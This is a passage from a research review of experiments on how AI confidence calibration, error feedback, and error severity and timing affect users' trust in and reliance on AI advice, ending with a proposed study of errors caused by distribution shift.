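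Bets are also an imperfect measure of belief. Wins and losses were equal in size, so to maximize their average earnings, participants should have bet all ten cents whenever their judgement was more likely right than wrong, but even the control group bet only seven. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore reflect a dislike of risk after losing money.

Biswas and colleagues asked people directly how accurate they believed the assistant was. These beliefs moved in the direction that Bayes' rule prescribes, but only about half as far. Such slow learning could help explain why bets recovered so slowly in the game, but it cannot explain why they fell so much. Bets may have fallen sharply because a run of confident errors that cost people money had more impact than the scattered errors in the later study.

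In the game, a developer who monitored only expected calibration error (ECE) could not have distinguished the system that kept people's trust from the one that lost it. Dhuliawala and colleagues report nearly the same ECE for every group, because a few confident errors barely change an average over 60 answers. They call the ordinary answers calibrated, but an answer with 60% confidence was always right, which is far from calibrated in the usual sense. The ordinary answers have an ECE of about 0.27 by the formula given at the start of this report.

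### Errors that users do not notice

Participants in the betting game learned about each error immediately, but outside an experiment people often never find out that an answer was wrong. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared what happens with and without such feedback. In the first experiment, 126 people tried to identify which of three places a photo was taken in. They gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

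Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI realised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI realised that it was underconfident. Most people in both groups thought the AI's confidence was about right, and they trusted it as much as the group with the well-calibrated AI did, but the miscalibration still made their choices worse.

| AI's average confidence | Rate of adopting wrong advice (%) | Rate of rejecting right advice (%) | Gain in accuracy from the advice (points) |
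|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | not compared | 83 | 6.5 |
| 70% | 28 | 73 | 11.9 |
| 80% | 41 | not compared | 7.2 |

The AI's advice still helped on average, but miscalibrated confidence removed almost half of the benefit. A questionnaire about trust would not have detected this problem.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave feedback after each practice photo. About three quarters now identified the problem correctly. People adopted less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its right advice, and their final accuracy was no better overall. Their trust in the AI's predictions also fell, although the AI was as accurate as before. Feedback did not significantly lower trust in the well-calibrated AI, so the drop in trust probably came from learning about the miscalibration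 rather than from seeing ordinary errors.

The two experiments help explain the betting game, where trust fell because people saw the errors and lost money on them. Without feedback, most people kept trusting a system whose confidence was misleading. They relied too much on the overconfident AI and too little on the underconfident one.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues studied how an AI's stated confidence affects single answers. They had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. The AI described its confidence as high, medium or low. The researchers counted advice as calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and as miscalibrated if the reverse was true. Calibrated advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points, compared with two points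 for miscalibrated advice.

Misleading confidence caused both over-reliance and under-reliance on the AI. The over-reliance index equals 1 when people abandon a right answer after wrong advice as often as they keep it. It was 0.14 with calibrated advice and 0.46 with miscalibrated advice. The under-reliance index covers people who began with a wrong answer, and equals 1 when they reject right advice as often as they accept it. It rose from 0.54 with calibrated advice to 6.29 with miscalibrated advice, so people ignored right advice most of the time if the AI sounded unsure. They also rated the AI as more useful when it sounded confident (2.48 out of 4, against 1.87). Whether the confidence was deserved made much less difference to the ratings (2.21 against 2.09).

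Every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference could come from which puzzles had misleading advice. The labels also apply to single answers, while calibration is measured across many. A well-calibrated system that is right on 90% of its high-confidence answers is still wrong on the other 10%, so users can encounter the kind of error Fregosi and colleagues studied even when a system's confidence is accurate on average.

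### The severity and timing of an error

When errors are obvious, their severity and timing may matter more than their number. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images that an AI had classified, either as possible military threats or as social media content harmful to children. The AI made either no errors or one false alarm, which came first, last or at a random point. Other people had rated each false alarm beforehand as severe or mild.

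Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5. The average was 3.03 for those assigned to severe errors and 3.27 for those assigned to mild ones. Average trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild one did. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Some people who saw an early error in the social media setting said the correct answers afterwards had won them over.

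A single error was enough to lower trust here, while one confident error had no clear effect in the betting game. The timing of the measurement may explain some of this difference. People who saw the error last rated their trust almost immediately, before the AI could restore it, so the study does not show how long the effect would have lasted.

Freel and colleagues conclude that users are less forgiving in military settings because individual comparisons between groups were significant only there, but the evidence for this is thin. In the military setting, trust was 0.85 points lower after a severe final error than with no error. In the social media setting, the gap was 0.55 points, which was not significant, but each group had only about 23 people. The overall difference between the two settings was also not significant. When the researchers excluded people who saw no errors, the combined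 effect of severity and timing weakened (p = 0.08).

### Imposed errors and errors caused by shift

In the betting game and the experiments on confidence and timing, the researchers decided when the AI would be wrong. This let them measure the effect of an error precisely, but none of the errors came from moving a model to unfamiliar text. These studies therefore support only the last step of the argument that unfamiliar text harms trust, which is that visible errors lower trust.

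Errors from a real shift might affect trust differently from those in the betting game, where the fault lasted for five questions and then disappeared. A model that does badly on legal text will keep doing badly for as long as a user asks about law, so lasting distrust would be justified for its legal answers, though not for its answers on other subjects. Users might also learn from these errors more easily, because the errors would share a topic or a style. But a user who asks a model about an unfamiliar subject is often the person least able to notice its errors, as the studies of fluent mistranslations suggest.

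Surveys cannot establish whether failures on unfamiliar text reduce users' trust. The West Health-Gallup survey of April 2026 found many people who used AI without trusting it, but it did not ask why they distrusted it. Even if repeated surveys showed use rising and stated trust falling, they would not show that distribution shift was the cause. People may hear about other users' bad experiences, or have to use AI at work whether they trust it or not. Average trust can also fall without anyone changing their mind, because new users may trust AI less than existing ones. If 80 of a chatbot's first 100 users trust it and only 40 of the next 100 do, the share of users who trust it falls from 80% to 60%. The universities that stopped using AI-text detectors do not provide clearer evidence, since they also cited cost and fairness.

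A direct test would use a model trained on one source, such as film reviews or medical texts. Participants would use it on new texts from that source and on texts from another, with its answers and confidence unaltered. Researchers would measure trust and reliance before and after, and tell only half of the participants which answers were wrong. The other half would show how often people notice such errors on their own.
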